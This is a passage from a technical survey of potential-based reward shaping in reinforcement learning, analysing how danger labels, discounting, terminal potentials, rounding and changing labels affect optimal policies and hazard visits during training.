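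In Cipollone and colleagues' experiments, episodes also ended after a fixed time, and the researchers deliberately kept the potential at that cut-off instead of setting it to zero. An episode that stops near the goal then has a higher shaped return than one that stops far away, whereas with zero potentials all failed episodes from the same start would have the same return. Keeping the potential breaks policy invariance, so they trained two learners on the same experience to recover the right policy. One learned from the shaped rewards and chose the actions, and the other learned from the base reward and provided the final policy.

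The results are averages over ten runs, and the step counts include the steps needed to train the simplified model. Every method learned the four-room task fairly easily. In the eight-room task, ordinary Q-learning didn't converge in a reasonable time, but the shaped agent reached the optimal policy faster than Delayed Q-learning, a method with a proven limit on the experience it needs. A version with zero potentials at the end of each episode learned much more slowly.

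The researchers then added false connections to the eight-room model. One version contained a direct passage to the goal from a room that had none, and another also contained a false passage into that room. Each error slowed learning, but the agent still found the optimal policy and did better than it did without guidance. These tasks had no hazards, so the results concern learning speed and not safety.

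Cipollone and colleagues also prove a bound on how much return the agent would lose if it followed the best policy for the shaped reward, where N is the number of groups:

loss ≤ 2N(ε + γν)/(1 − γ)².

Here ε measures how differently this policy and the truly optimal one move between groups, and ν measures how much the optimal value varies among the cells where an agent can enter a group from a given neighbour. With eight groups and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1,600 × (ε + 0.9ν). No policy can lose more than 1 in these tasks, so the bound is informative only if ε + 0.9ν is below about 0.0006.

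The definition of ν is more useful in practice than the bound. If two rooms share a single door, ν is zero for that connection, since the agent always enters at the same cell. A "danger" label can cover both cells next to the goal and cells far from it, so one value can't describe them all. A designer who wants to compute levels should therefore group cells by location as well as by danger. The simplified model must also include the damage, or the agent may get a higher potential for entering a hazardous shortcut.

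### A potential that ranks safety first

Designers may want a potential to express priorities among several requirements. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) sorts a robot's requirements into safety, target and comfort, in that order of importance. For a car on a race track, the safety requirement is to avoid the walls and the target is to complete a lap. Five comfort requirements cover matters such as speed and smooth steering.

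The safety score S is 1 if the car is safe and 0 if it is not, so it acts as a label with two classes. The target score T rises from 0 to 1 over the lap, and each comfort score also lies between 0 and 1. If C is the sum of the five comfort scores, the potential is

Ψ = S + S × T + S × T × C.

A car halfway round the track in perfect comfort has a potential of 1 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 4. If it hits a wall, S becomes 0, which makes the whole potential 0, so the car loses 4 on that move.

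The guarantee concerns a base reward that contains no safety term, although the shaping appears to give a strong incentive for safety. The base reward gives 1 for reaching the target and nothing else. A crash ends the episode, so it affects this reward only by preventing the agent from reaching the target. Suppose one policy completes the lap in 99% of episodes and crashes in the rest, while another completes it in 98% and runs out of time without crashing in the rest. The base reward ranks the first policy higher. Berducci and colleagues' own evaluation score gives safety twice the weight of the target and, leaving comfort aside, would rank the second policy higher, by 1.49 to 1.485.

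The proof also has a gap at the end of an episode. The theorem requires a potential of zero at every terminal state, but the definition of Ψ doesn't set it to zero there. The car starts with a potential of 1. If a finished lap keeps its potential of up to 7, the shaping rewards sum to 6 for a perfectly comfortable lap and to −1 for a crash at any point on the track. The shaping would then change the objective, here in favor of safety.

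Discounting causes a further mismatch. The shaping reward is Ψ(s') − Ψ(s), without γ, and the proof applies only to undiscounted returns. But *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021), an earlier version by Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, trained its agents with γ = 0.99. In the example grid, omitting γ from the formula would make the short route's shaping total −0.9p + 0.729p = −0.171p. This is the same as a direct penalty of 0.1p on each hazard cell. With γ = 0.99, the equivalent penalty would be 0.01p per cell.

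The earlier paper tested trained agents in 50 random episodes per task and compared several ways of constructing the reward:

| Task | Safe, with ranked potential | Safe and reached target, with ranked potential | Safe, with the safest reward tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 97% | 73% | 99% |
| Following another car | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 91% | 91% | 98% |
| Walking on flat ground | 96% | 96% | 99% |
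| Walking among obstacles | 85% | 85% | 98% |

In every task, the ranked potential was close to the best at combining safety with reaching the target. In the task with obstacles, the reward with 98% safety produced agents that never reached the target. Although the ranked potential puts safety first, another reward led to safer behaviour in four of the five tasks. With the ranked potential, the spacecraft still failed on safety in 9% of episodes, and the walker among obstacles in 15%.

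A follow-up, *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022), moves the safety requirements from the potential into constraints, leaving only the target and comfort scores in the potential. The agent maximises return subject to a limit on a separately counted cost. The paper's invariance result therefore concerns the best policy among those that satisfy the constraints.

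## Conditions under which the guarantee fails

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged because the agent gets back all the reward it loses on entering a labelled cell. Small changes to the formula, or to how a program looks up the labels, can stop these losses and gains from cancelling. The shaping then acts partly as a direct penalty, or even as a reward for entering hazards, and the quality of the labels can affect the optimal policy.

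The examples below use the grid with only the short and long routes. The only base reward is 10 at the goal. Unless stated otherwise, γ is 0.9, and the short route's discounted return is 2.51 higher than the long route's. Hazard cells have potential −p, and all other cells have potential 0.

### Fatal hazards and other endings

When an episode ends after T moves, its discounted shaping rewards add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The policy can affect the final state s_T but not the start state s₀. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two terminal states. One has a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering them from a state with a potential of 0 gives shaped rewards of 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no base reward whenever γ is above about 0.10.

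Potential-based shaping can change the optimal policy if terminal states have nonzero potentials. Setting those potentials to zero prevents this. Ng, Harada and Russell left the shaping reward undefined for moves out of a goal because the agent never makes one, but Grześ points out that the goal's potential also affects the reward for the move that reaches it. Bahrpeyma notes that if an algorithm learns the potential, the designer has to set it to zero explicitly at terminal states, because learning may not produce that value.

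A fatal hazard must therefore have a potential of 0, the same as the goal, although it is the worst state in the task. An agent that steps into it from a safe cell with a potential of 0 receives no shaping reward. If a ring of "caution" cells at −1 surrounds the hazard, the agent receives 0 − (−1) = +1 when it dies. From a cell at −5, it receives +5. These rewards only return what the agent lost on the way in, so they don't make dying worthwhile, but they are positive where a designer would expect a penalty.

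Positive potentials make the shaping reward for entering a terminal state negative instead of positive. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, every non-terminal state has a potential between 0 and 0.9, terminal states have 0, and the goal gives a reward of 1, so the last move to the goal still earns at least 0.1. In a task with a fatal hazard, the same potential would subtract up to 0.9 from the agent's reward when it died. This penalty would cancel against earlier shaping rewards, so a route that was optimal without shaping would remain optimal.

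Giving a fatal hazard a potential of −p instead of zero changes the objective. It adds −γ^T p to every trajectory that ends there, which is the same as a direct penalty of γp for dying. In the earlier example where the hazards are fatal and each move has a reward of −2, dying on move 2 returns −3.80 and the long route returns −6.61. If the hazard's potential is zero, the agent walks into it whatever the other potentials are, but with a potential of −p, the agent takes the long route once p exceeds 3.47. The designer may want this change, but the penalty's size and labels need the same care as those of any other direct penalty.

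Without discounting, terminal states can share any potential, because it changes every episode's return by the same amount. Grześ shows this by writing the task as a linear program, an optimisation problem whose variables are how often the agent takes each action in each state. With discounting, a shared potential can change which policy is best, because it has a larger effect on shorter episodes. Suppose the goal reward is 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and a detector labels the goal "danger", which has potential −p. If the shaping code keeps that potential at the goal, the last move gives a reward of 10 − 0.9p. This is negative when p is above 11.1, and the agent's best policy is then to avoid the goal.

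The same rule covers time limits. If training stops an episode after a fixed number of moves, Grześ requires the final state to have zero potential, even though that state keeps its usual potential in other episodes. An agent standing in a hazard when time runs out therefore receives +p.

Programs that treat a time limit as an interruption are an exception. They add the estimated value of the last state to the final reward, as if the episode had continued. The shaped estimate already has the potential Φ subtracted from it, so the program has to keep Φ in the final shaping reward for the two terms to cancel.

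#### Episodes with a single decision

In some training of language models, the model writes a whole response, a classifier assigns it a category of harm, and the episode ends. If the program treats the response as one action, the only shaping reward is

F = γ × 0 − Φ(prompt) = −Φ(prompt).

If the program resets the potential to zero when a response ends, the shaping reward is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it can't change which response the model learns to prefer or guide its learning. If the program instead leaves a response labelled "severe" with a potential of −p, the model loses γp for that response, which is a direct penalty.

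A program can treat each word as a move and assign potentials to unfinished responses. It could then penalize the model partway through a response, but the guarantee would still require the finished response to have a potential of zero, whatever its category.

### Shaping rewards that don't cancel

The next table shows what happens when a program leaves out part of the formula. The long route crosses no labelled cells, so its shaping total is zero in every row.

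| Shaping reward | Total on the short route | Agent takes the long route when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | 0 | never |
| Φ(s') − Φ(s), without γ | −0.171p | 14.7 |
| γΦ(s') − Φ(s), but 0 on the final move | −0.729p | 3.4 |
| Only the negative values of γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | −0.81p | 3.1 |
| Direct penalty of p | −1.71p | 1.5 |

#### A missing or mismatched discount factor

As mentioned earlier, leaving out γ has the same effect as a small direct penalty on each hazard cell. The general formula shows why:

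Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s').

The part in brackets cancels as usual, but the last term doesn't, so coarse labels cause all the same problems on a smaller scale. Grześ gives this form as an example of shaping that preserves optimal policies only for particular transition probabilities.

Omitting γ from the shaping term can make the agent avoid the goal when potentials are positive. Suppose every non-terminal cell has a potential of c. Without γ, an agent that wanders forever gains and loses nothing from shaping, while an agent that reaches the goal loses c on the last move. If c is greater than the goal reward of 10, wandering is better. With γ included, the wandering agent loses (1 − γ)c on every move, for a discounted total of c, which removes the advantage.

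A program may also use different discount factors for shaping and learning. If shaping uses g and the agent maximises returns discounted by γ, the leftover penalty is (g − γ)p per hazard cell, which is a bonus when g is smaller than γ.

For example, someone might raise the agent's discount factor to 0.99 and forget to change the 0.9 in the shaping code. At p = 5, every move between the two hazard cells then gives a reward of 0.5. Moving back and forth between them forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. This is far more than the 4.5 the agent lost on entering and the 10 it could earn at the goal, so the optimal policy is to stay in the hazard.

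#### Charges without refunds

A designer might keep the penalty for entering a hazard but remove the reward for leaving, because it may seem odd to reward an agent for having been in danger. The agent then loses 0.9p on move 2, with no later reward to offset it. Discounted by one move, this reduces the return by 0.81p, and the agent gives up the short route at a penalty of about 3.1. This version penalizes the agent once for a whole hazard zone, however many labelled cells it crosses inside.

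The opposite mistake, keeping only the positive shaping rewards, is worse. The agent then receives p each time it leaves a hazard and gets no penalty for going back in. Once p is above about 2.1, stepping in and out of the first hazard cell forever yields a higher return than going to the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent rode in circles for a similar reason.

A program can also fail to return a penalty because of how it handles the final move. Grześ first proposed setting the shaping reward for that move to zero, but later explained that this leaves the potential of the last state before the ending uncancelled. On the short route this state is a hazard cell, so the agent never receives the 0.729p that its last move should return.

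Later shaping rewards can also fail to offset earlier penalties when an algorithm judges each action separately. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on tasks that take many turns, such as household chores described in text. It estimates the potential of each observation as the average return of the attempts that passed through it. An action's credit depends partly on how its potential difference compares with those of other actions taken after the same observation. In one failed attempt to put a heated mug in a cabinet, this method gave more credit to opening the right cabinet than to the detours that followed.

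The credit this method gives an action includes that action's potential difference but not the next action's, so the two never cancel. By default, the method also omits γ from the potential difference, and it replaces the terminal potential with the final reward. Zheng and colleagues accordingly describe the potential as a training signal and do not claim policy invariance. This is reasonable when the potential estimates future reward, because the difference then estimates how much an action helped. If the potential were a table of danger labels, the method would discourage entering labelled states for as long as it gave that credit any weight.

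### Rounding and clipping

Rounding the shaping rewards can break the guarantee, because the rounding errors may not cancel. The guarantee holds for any fixed table of potentials, so it survives rounding the potentials themselves.

The possible loss has a simple bound. Suppose rounding changes the shaping reward on each move by at most ε. Along any trajectory, the discounted errors add up to at most

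ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

At worst, the errors lower the return of the best policy by this amount and raise the return of another policy by the same amount. A policy that is optimal for the rounded rewards therefore falls short of the best return under the base reward by at most

2ε/(1 − γ).

The best policy still ranks above any policy whose return is lower by more than the bound. Rounding to one decimal place gives an ε of 0.05 and a bound of 1.0. The short route's return is 2.51 higher than the long route's, so rounding can't reverse their order.

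The bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. If the program rounds to whole numbers, ε is 0.5 and the bound is 10, which equals the reward at the goal. Yet with p = 4, the shaping rewards of −3.6, 0.4 and 4 become −4, 0 and 4, which lowers the short route's return by only 0.68. Leaving out γ would have the same effect. Rounding to whole numbers can never make the agent choose the long route over the short one here, because only the three moves into, between and out of the hazard cells have errors, and these can't exceed 1.22 in total.

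A larger discount factor makes the bound weaker still. With γ = 0.99, rounding to one decimal place gives a bound of 10, while the short route leads by only 0.38. A designer who relied on the bound alone would have to keep errors below about 0.002 per move. If episodes have a known maximum length T, multiplying the bound by 1 − γ^T tightens it, but only by 37% for tasks of 100 moves at γ = 0.99.

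Large losses occur when the agent can repeat a move whose error is in its favor. Let γ be 0.99 and p be 60. A move between hazard cells should give 0.6, but rounding makes it 1. An agent that moves back and forth between them forever collects a discounted total of 100 instead of 60. Continuing to the goal from the first hazard cell is worth 70.3, including the refund for leaving, so the rounding error makes the agent stay in the hazard.

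Clipping usually causes larger errors than rounding. Some algorithms limit the total reward on each move to the range from −1 to 1, as DQN did for Atari games. At p = 5 and γ = 0.9, clipping reduces the penalty for entering a hazard from 4.5 to 1 and lowers the goal's reward to 1, but leaves the reward of 0.5 for moving between hazard cells unchanged. From the start, the short route then returns 0.23, the long route 0.48, and moving between the hazard cells forever 3.15.

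Dividing all rewards and potentials by the same constant avoids this. It brings the rewards into a convenient range without changing how any two policies compare.

### Labels that change during training

Designers revise labels, and detectors improve with more data. In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. If Φ_t is the potential in use when the agent reaches its state at time t, the shaping reward for the next move is

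F_t = γΦ_{t+1}(s') − Φ_t(s).

The shaping reward for arriving in s' uses the potential Φ_{t+1}(s'), and the next shaping reward subtracts the same value. The two terms cancel, so the total is again −Φ₀(s₀), provided that the potentials stay within fixed bounds and terminal states have zero potential.

The program therefore has to remember the potential it used when the agent arrived. Suppose the label on the second hazard cell changes from −5 to −1 while the agent is in it. The agent gets 5 back on leaving if the program uses the remembered value, but only 1 if it uses the new one, a discounted loss of 2.92. If the label weakened like this on every trip, the loss would exceed the short route's lead of 2.51.

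What the potential depends on also matters. Bahrpeyma separates cases that the single formula hides:

- If the potential depends only on time, such as a table of labels that the designer revises on fixed dates, the guarantee holds for the original task with the time added to the state.
- If it depends on a summary that evolves by fixed rules, such as a probability estimate of where the agent is, that summary has to become part of the state.
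- If it depends on the agent's own value estimates or policy, the state would have to include the learner itself. A guarantee for that enlarged process does not imply that the original task keeps its optimal policies.
- If it uses information that arrives only later, and the program updates just one half of a pair, the terms no longer cancel.

A detector that engineers retrain on the agent's accidents belongs to the third case, since its labels depend on what the agent has learned. The shaping rewards still cancel along every trajectory if the potential computed on arrival at each state is stored and reused on departure. But the rewards keep changing as the agent learns, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will converge to an optimal policy.

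#### Stored experience

Many algorithms keep past moves in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. When the potential changes, the shaping rewards stored there become out of date. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways to update them.

A program can recompute both terms of a stored move's shaping reward under the current potential. If the potential of the hazard cells has changed from −5 to −2, a stored move between two of them gives 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 with a discount factor of 0.9, which is correct for the new potential. The learner is then working on an ordinary shaped task with a fixed potential until the next revision changes the potential and therefore the task.

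If the program updates only the arrival term, the same move gives −1.8 + 5 = 3.2. Entering the hazard gives −1.8, and leaving it still gives 5. The short route's shaping rewards add up to a bonus of 4.62 for crossing the hazards. If the label had changed from −2 to −5 instead, they would add up to a penalty of 4.62.

Keeping stored rewards unchanged can also cause problems, because the algorithm combines moves from different episodes. If the buffer holds mostly old moves into a hazard and recent moves out of it, the average penalty for entering and the average offsetting reward for leaving come from different potentials.

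*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* retrains its potential throughout training and recomputes the stored shaping rewards after each update. It bases its claim of policy invariance on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem. Bahrpeyma objects that the published description leaves unclear whether the program recomputes both potential terms in each shaping reward. Bahrpeyma also argues that recomputing both would produce a series of fixed-potential tasks, not the process the theorem describes. The instruction to recompute the rewards with the updated model suggests that both terms change. If so, each task in the series has the same optimal policies as the unshaped task, and the remaining question is whether the learner keeps up with the changes.

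### Noisy labels and labels that depend on the past

If a program reads the detector again when the agent leaves a cell, the penalty applied on entry may differ from the amount returned on exit. These differences average out if the detector's errors are unrelated to how the agent reached the cell or what it does next.

Suppose that each reading of a state s has an average of Φ̄(s). The average shaping reward is then

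E[F] = γΦ̄(s') − Φ̄(s).

Averaged over the detector's readings, the shaping is potential-based with the mean potential Φ̄, so the expected return of every policy changes by the same constant. If a detector misses a hazard cell on 30% of readings, the cell's average potential is −0.7p instead of −p, which still leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Terminal states still need a potential of zero, so the program must not read a label there.

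Mismatches don't average out if readings depend on the agent's history. For example, a camera system might recognise a hazard only after the agent has spent a moment in it, so it labels each hazard cell "safe" when the agent arrives and "danger" when it leaves. The agent incurs no penalty for entering each cell and receives p for leaving it, which gives the short route a bonus of 1.54p.

The guarantee also fails when an alarm sounds on arrival and then falls silent. The agent is penalized on entering each cell and gets nothing back, which lowers its return by 1.54p and makes it switch routes at p = 1.63. Either this alarm or the slow camera could have the same overall error rate as a detector with independent errors. Remembering the arrival reading restores the cancellation for both detectors, but the slow camera then provides no warning.

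Sometimes the danger depends on the past, as when a corridor is safe until the agent has set off an alarm. The state then has to include whether the alarm has gone off. *Reward machines* are a common way to keep track of such events. Each consists of a small set of stages and rules for moving between them when a detector reports an event. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must fetch coffee and then visit an office. Whether the agent should earn a reward for reaching the office depends on both its position and its stage.

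Real detectors miss events or report false ones, so Parac and colleagues have the agent maintain a probability for each stage of the task and use these probabilities to set extra rewards that guide learning. The method also learns the reward machine and replaces it when the agent produces a sequence of events that probably doesn't fit the current one. In their tests, it performed about as well as methods with a handwritten reward machine, and better than a neural network that had to learn what to remember.

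Potentials for danger labels should be attached to the stage or to the probabilities, and the agent should see these too. Bahrpeyma classes a fixed potential of this kind as ordinary shaping on a larger state. If a revision replaces the stages partway through an episode, the program again has to remember the potential's value from when the agent arrived in a state and use that value when the agent leaves.

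### Labels on actions

Some labels describe actions and not states. Braking hard may be dangerous on ice and safe elsewhere, and a supervisor may flag one particular move. A designer can then use a potential Φ(s, a), with the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a),

where a' is the action the agent takes next. The shaping total from any point onwards is then −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action the agent is about to take. This is why the agent has to add the potential back before it compares actions.

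If the agent doesn't add the potential back when comparing actions, dangerous actions look better than they are. Suppose the base reward includes the true damage, so that the short route is worth −1.26 and the long route 4.78, and that the agent commits to a route with its first move. The designer labels the first move of the short route "danger" and gives it a potential of −7. Its shaped value is then −1.26 + 7 = 5.74, which is higher than 4.78, so the penalty leads an agent that picks the highest value to take the dangerous route. Adding the potential back restores the value to −1.26.

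#### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Designers often find it easier to write down a reward for good or bad moves than a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method called dynamic potential-based advice, which was supposed to convert any such reward into a potential. Their algorithm learns Φ(s, a) as a second set of action values, using the advice with its sign reversed as the reward. If A(s, a) is the advice, Φ settles where

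Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s', a').

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a), so the shaping reward ends up equal to the advice. If the advice is to subtract p for entering a hazard, the agent eventually receives a direct penalty of p.

Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the optimal policy would stay the same if Φ started at zero, because they believed the agent only had to add back the initial potential Φ₀, which would then be zero. Behboudian and colleagues found that this correction is right only for the agent's first action. At time t, the shaped values differ from the true ones by the current potential Φ_t, which is no longer zero once the algorithm has learned something.

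The researchers confirmed this on a four-cell grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and advice that rewarded moving away from it. Over 50 runs, agents trained with the original method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration. The original experiments had used only helpful advice, so they could not have revealed the problem.

Adding back Φ_t restored the optimal policy, but the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents without advice, even when the advice pointed towards the goal. Behboudian and colleagues explain that rewarding good moves makes their potentials more and more negative. The agent adds back the latest and most negative value, although earlier shaping rewards used less negative ones, and this discourages the moves that the advice recommends.

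#### Advice that fades

Behboudian and colleagues propose a simpler method called *policy invariant explicit shaping*, or PIES. The agent learns its action values Q from the base reward alone and learns the advice values Φ separately. When it acts greedily, it picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. Danger labels can therefore steer the agent away from flagged actions early in training, while the final policy depends only on the base reward.

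On the four-cell grid, PIES found the optimal policy with bad advice and sped up learning slightly with good advice. The gain was clearer on a 20 × 20 grid and in balancing a pole on a cart. However, the researchers chose C, the number of episodes over which the advice fades, to suit the advice. On the four-cell grid, they used 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know how good the labels are has to guess C, and the agent needs enough training after the advice has gone to correct what it learned from bad advice.

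#### Returning or correcting the shaping reward

Another approach accepts an arbitrary shaping reward and reverses it later. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier method of this kind, Generalized Reward Matching, for comparison. It can reverse each shaping reward after a chosen number of moves, adjusted for discounting. If the delay is one move, a penalty of γp for entering a hazard is returned as p on the next move, as with a label potential. A related method reverses all the shaping rewards at the end of the episode. With a direct penalty of 2 on the short route, it would add 4.69 to the reward for the last move. Neither method can leave a lasting penalty for dying.

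Forbes and colleagues also propose a method of their own, ADOPS, that changes a shaping reward F only where it would alter the agent's choice. Let V_E be the highest value available in a state under the base reward, and Q_E the value of the action taken. Let V_I be the most shaping reward the agent can collect while following a policy that is optimal for the base reward. If the action is worse than the best one, ADOPS adds

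min(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s') − F − κ),

where κ is a tiny positive number. This lowers the action's shaped value just enough to keep it below that of the best action. If the action is one of the best, ADOPS adds max(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s') − F), which raises its shaped value if necessary.

Suppose the agent again commits to a route with its first move, the base reward leaves out the damage, and the designer subtracts 2 for each hazard cell. The short route would return 3.87 and the long route 4.78, so the penalty would make the agent switch to the long route. ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 0.91 from the first move of the long route, which leaves the short route just ahead. With a penalty of 1, the short route would still be best, so ADOPS would change nothing.

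Unlike potential-based shaping, ADOPS allows the total shaping reward to depend on what the agent does. Forbes and colleagues tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Such a bonus can also make agents seek out risky behaviour, which earlier researchers called "dancing with skulls". ADOPS did better than the plain bonus, but the other optimality-preserving methods, including PIES, did not.

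The exact guarantee requires the true values V_E, Q_E and V_I, which the agent doesn't know. ADOPS uses the learner's own estimates instead, and if these are poor near a rarely visited hazard, the correction can be wrong there. Bahrpeyma notes that the guarantee also assumes that training ends with stable policies.

Passing a safety penalty through ADOPS also removes the protection the penalty was meant to give. In the two-route example, the uncorrected penalty of 2 would have kept the agent out of two severe hazards, but with the correction the agent again takes the route through them.

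## What shaped agents do near hazards during training

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but an agent follows many worse policies before it finds that one. If the agent is a real robot, every hazard it enters during training does damage, whatever it eventually learns. Keeping such visits rare is known as safe exploration. The shaping theorem doesn't limit hazard visits during training, and in one experiment, adding a potential more than doubled the share of early episodes that ended in lava.

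### Why learning differs when the optimum does not

The shaping rewards cancel only over a whole episode, but learning algorithms adjust the policy after single moves or short stretches of moves.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, trains two neural networks. One chooses actions. The other, called the critic, estimates the return V(s) still to come from each state s. After a move from s to s' with reward r, PPO computes the error

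δ = r + γV(s') − V(s).

A positive error means the move turned out better than the critic estimated, and PPO makes that move more likely. Errors on later moves count too, but with common settings an error about 11 moves later counts half as much.

A critic that has fully learned the shaped task estimates V − Φ, and the shaping then drops out of the error:

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ(V(s') − Φ(s')) − (V(s) − Φ(s)) = r + γV(s') − V(s).

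Early in training, though, the critic's estimates are close to zero. Suppose the agent steps into lava from a cell with a potential of −0.5. Lava is a terminal state with a potential of zero, so the shaping reward is +0.5. The error is also about +0.5, so PPO makes stepping into lava more likely. A trained critic's estimate would already include the 0.5, plus whatever the agent could still earn at the goal, so the error would be negative.

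Q-learning has the same problem because, as Wiewiora showed, the potential acts as the initial Q-values. Dying is worth 0, so it can look better than untried actions that start at −0.5.

Many programs rescale rewards by a running measure of their size, so adding shaping can weaken the signal from the goal. The critic may also never learn V − Φ accurately if the agent sees only its surroundings but the potential depends on the whole map.

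### Deaths in the lava grid

Nodirjon Khabibullaev and Rajat Dandekar measured these effects in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. They trained PPO agents on two 9 × 9 grids from MiniGrid, a collection of simple test environments. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava with one opening separates the start from the goal. In SimpleCrossing, a wall replaces the lava. The layout changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch of cells. It receives a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, with less for slower episodes, and 0 for dying.

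The experiments compared two potentials, both rising from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. One is based on the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other on the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. The discount factor was 0.99. Each combination of reward, grid and view had ten runs of 3 million steps, for a total of 160 runs.

The table gives the results for LavaCrossing. Early deaths are the share of episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava, and final success is the share of test episodes after training that reached the goal.

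| Added reward | Early deaths, 7 × 7 view | Early deaths, 5 × 5 view | Final success, 7 × 7 view | Final success, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 18.7% | 76% | 71% |
| Shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 43.0% | 93% | 89% |
| Straight-line potential | 53.3% | 58.2% | 61% | 71% |
| Straight-line potential, lowered next to lava | 56.3% | – | 64% | – |
| Bonus for progress, no penalty for retreat | 7.7% | – | 0% | – |

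The straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths with either view and did not detectably speed up learning. The shortest-path potential also raised deaths, but agents trained with it learned much faster. With the larger view, their average success rate over all of training was 0.84, compared with 0.56 without shaping and 0.45 with the straight-line potential.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar registered their tests of learning speed before the runs. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping is barely significant at the 5% level with the larger view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). They didn't register a test of deaths, so those figures are exploratory, but the increase under the straight-line potential is large, at 39 percentage points with the smaller view (95% interval 30 to 48). The number of deaths probably grew proportionally more than the share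 of episodes ending in death, because an agent that dies early fits more episodes into the same number of steps.

The reward for stepping into lava is one likely cause of the deaths. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives +0.5 for that step and about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. But this doesn't explain why the straight-line potential led to so many more deaths than the shortest-path one. At the same distance, the shortest-path potential gives +0.5 for stepping into lava and about +0.09 for the best step towards the goal, so the incentive to step into lava is about as strong.

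The difference probably arises once the agent is beside the lava. The shortest-path potential then rewards every move along the lava towards the opening. If the opening lies away from the goal, the straight-line potential penalizes those moves, so the agent may stay beside the lava until it steps in. Agents with the shortest-path potential also learned how to cross sooner, so they had fewer early episodes in which they could die.

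The unshaped agents' main problem was finding the opening. After about 100,000 steps, they mostly failed by running out of time, usually before crossing the line. By the end of training, agents that always took their preferred action never died. When they sampled actions randomly from their policy, as PPO does during training, they died in 1.8% of episodes. Some of the danger therefore comes from exploration and remains after the agent has learned a safe policy.

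Shaping didn't always speed up learning. In SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, the straight-line potential reduced average success from 0.94 to 0.82 (p = 0.002). With the larger view, unshaped agents already averaged 0.89, so shaping had little room to improve success. A registered test of whether shaping helps more when the agent sees less found no detectable difference.

These results come from one algorithm, with one group of settings, on two small grids. The effect on deaths could be much smaller or larger in a larger task.

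### A warning label next to the lava

In one condition, Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the straight-line potential by 0.118 in every cell next to lava, which comes close to using a "caution" label as a potential. Average success during training rose by 0.02 (p = 1.0), but the 95% interval runs from −0.29 to +0.32, so ten runs per condition could have missed a substantial benefit or harm. Early deaths were 56.3% with the label and 53.3% without it, so there is no sign that the warning kept agents out of the lava.

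The agent loses about 0.12 when it steps next to the lava, which roughly cancels the reward for making progress. It gets the 0.12 back when it leaves, even if it leaves by dying. Stepping into lava halfway to the goal therefore gives +0.62 instead of +0.5. The only way through is an opening next to lava, so it has the same label.

A positive potential penalizes dying instead. If the designer adds 1 to the potential of every non-terminal cell, stepping into lava halfway to the goal gives −0.5 without the extra label, which could discourage early deaths. But under the shortest-path potential, the last step to the goal also loses 0.92, almost as much as the reward for reaching it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried this shift only in the grid without lava, so its effect on deaths is unknown.

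### How a constant can help or hurt

The size of the constant depends on the learner's initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko tested Q-learning agents in a 25 × 25 grid with the ideal potential, the optimal value of each state. An agent whose estimates started at 0 soon found good routes, but agents whose estimates started at −1 or 1 didn't converge within 100,000 steps.

In a task where every ordinary move has the same reward r, and the estimates start at Q₀, their formula amounts to adding the constant

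k = r/(1 − γ) − Q₀

to every non-terminal potential. An ordinary move between states with zero original potential then leaves the estimate where it started, so the learner responds only to the information in the potential.

This can require a large constant. In a grid with a reward of −1 per move, γ = 0.95 and initial estimates of zero, k is −20. The shift adds 1 to every ordinary move, which cancels the step penalty, and adds 20 to any move that ends the episode. Müller and Kudenko found that runs with this constant either learned very quickly or failed to learn within 250,000 steps. In some of the failed runs, the agent kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time, because it had received the 20 there. If the grid had contained a fatal hazard, the agent would have received the same bonus for entering it, since that would also have ended the episode.

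They also tested constants with DQN on two standard control tasks, with ten runs per setting. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 per step until it drops the pole or leaves the track. Zero and positive constants helped it learn, while negative ones left its performance close to zero. In Mountain Car, the agent loses 1 per step until it gets a weak car up a hill. It solved this task reliably only with constants of 0 and −100, and −100 worked best.

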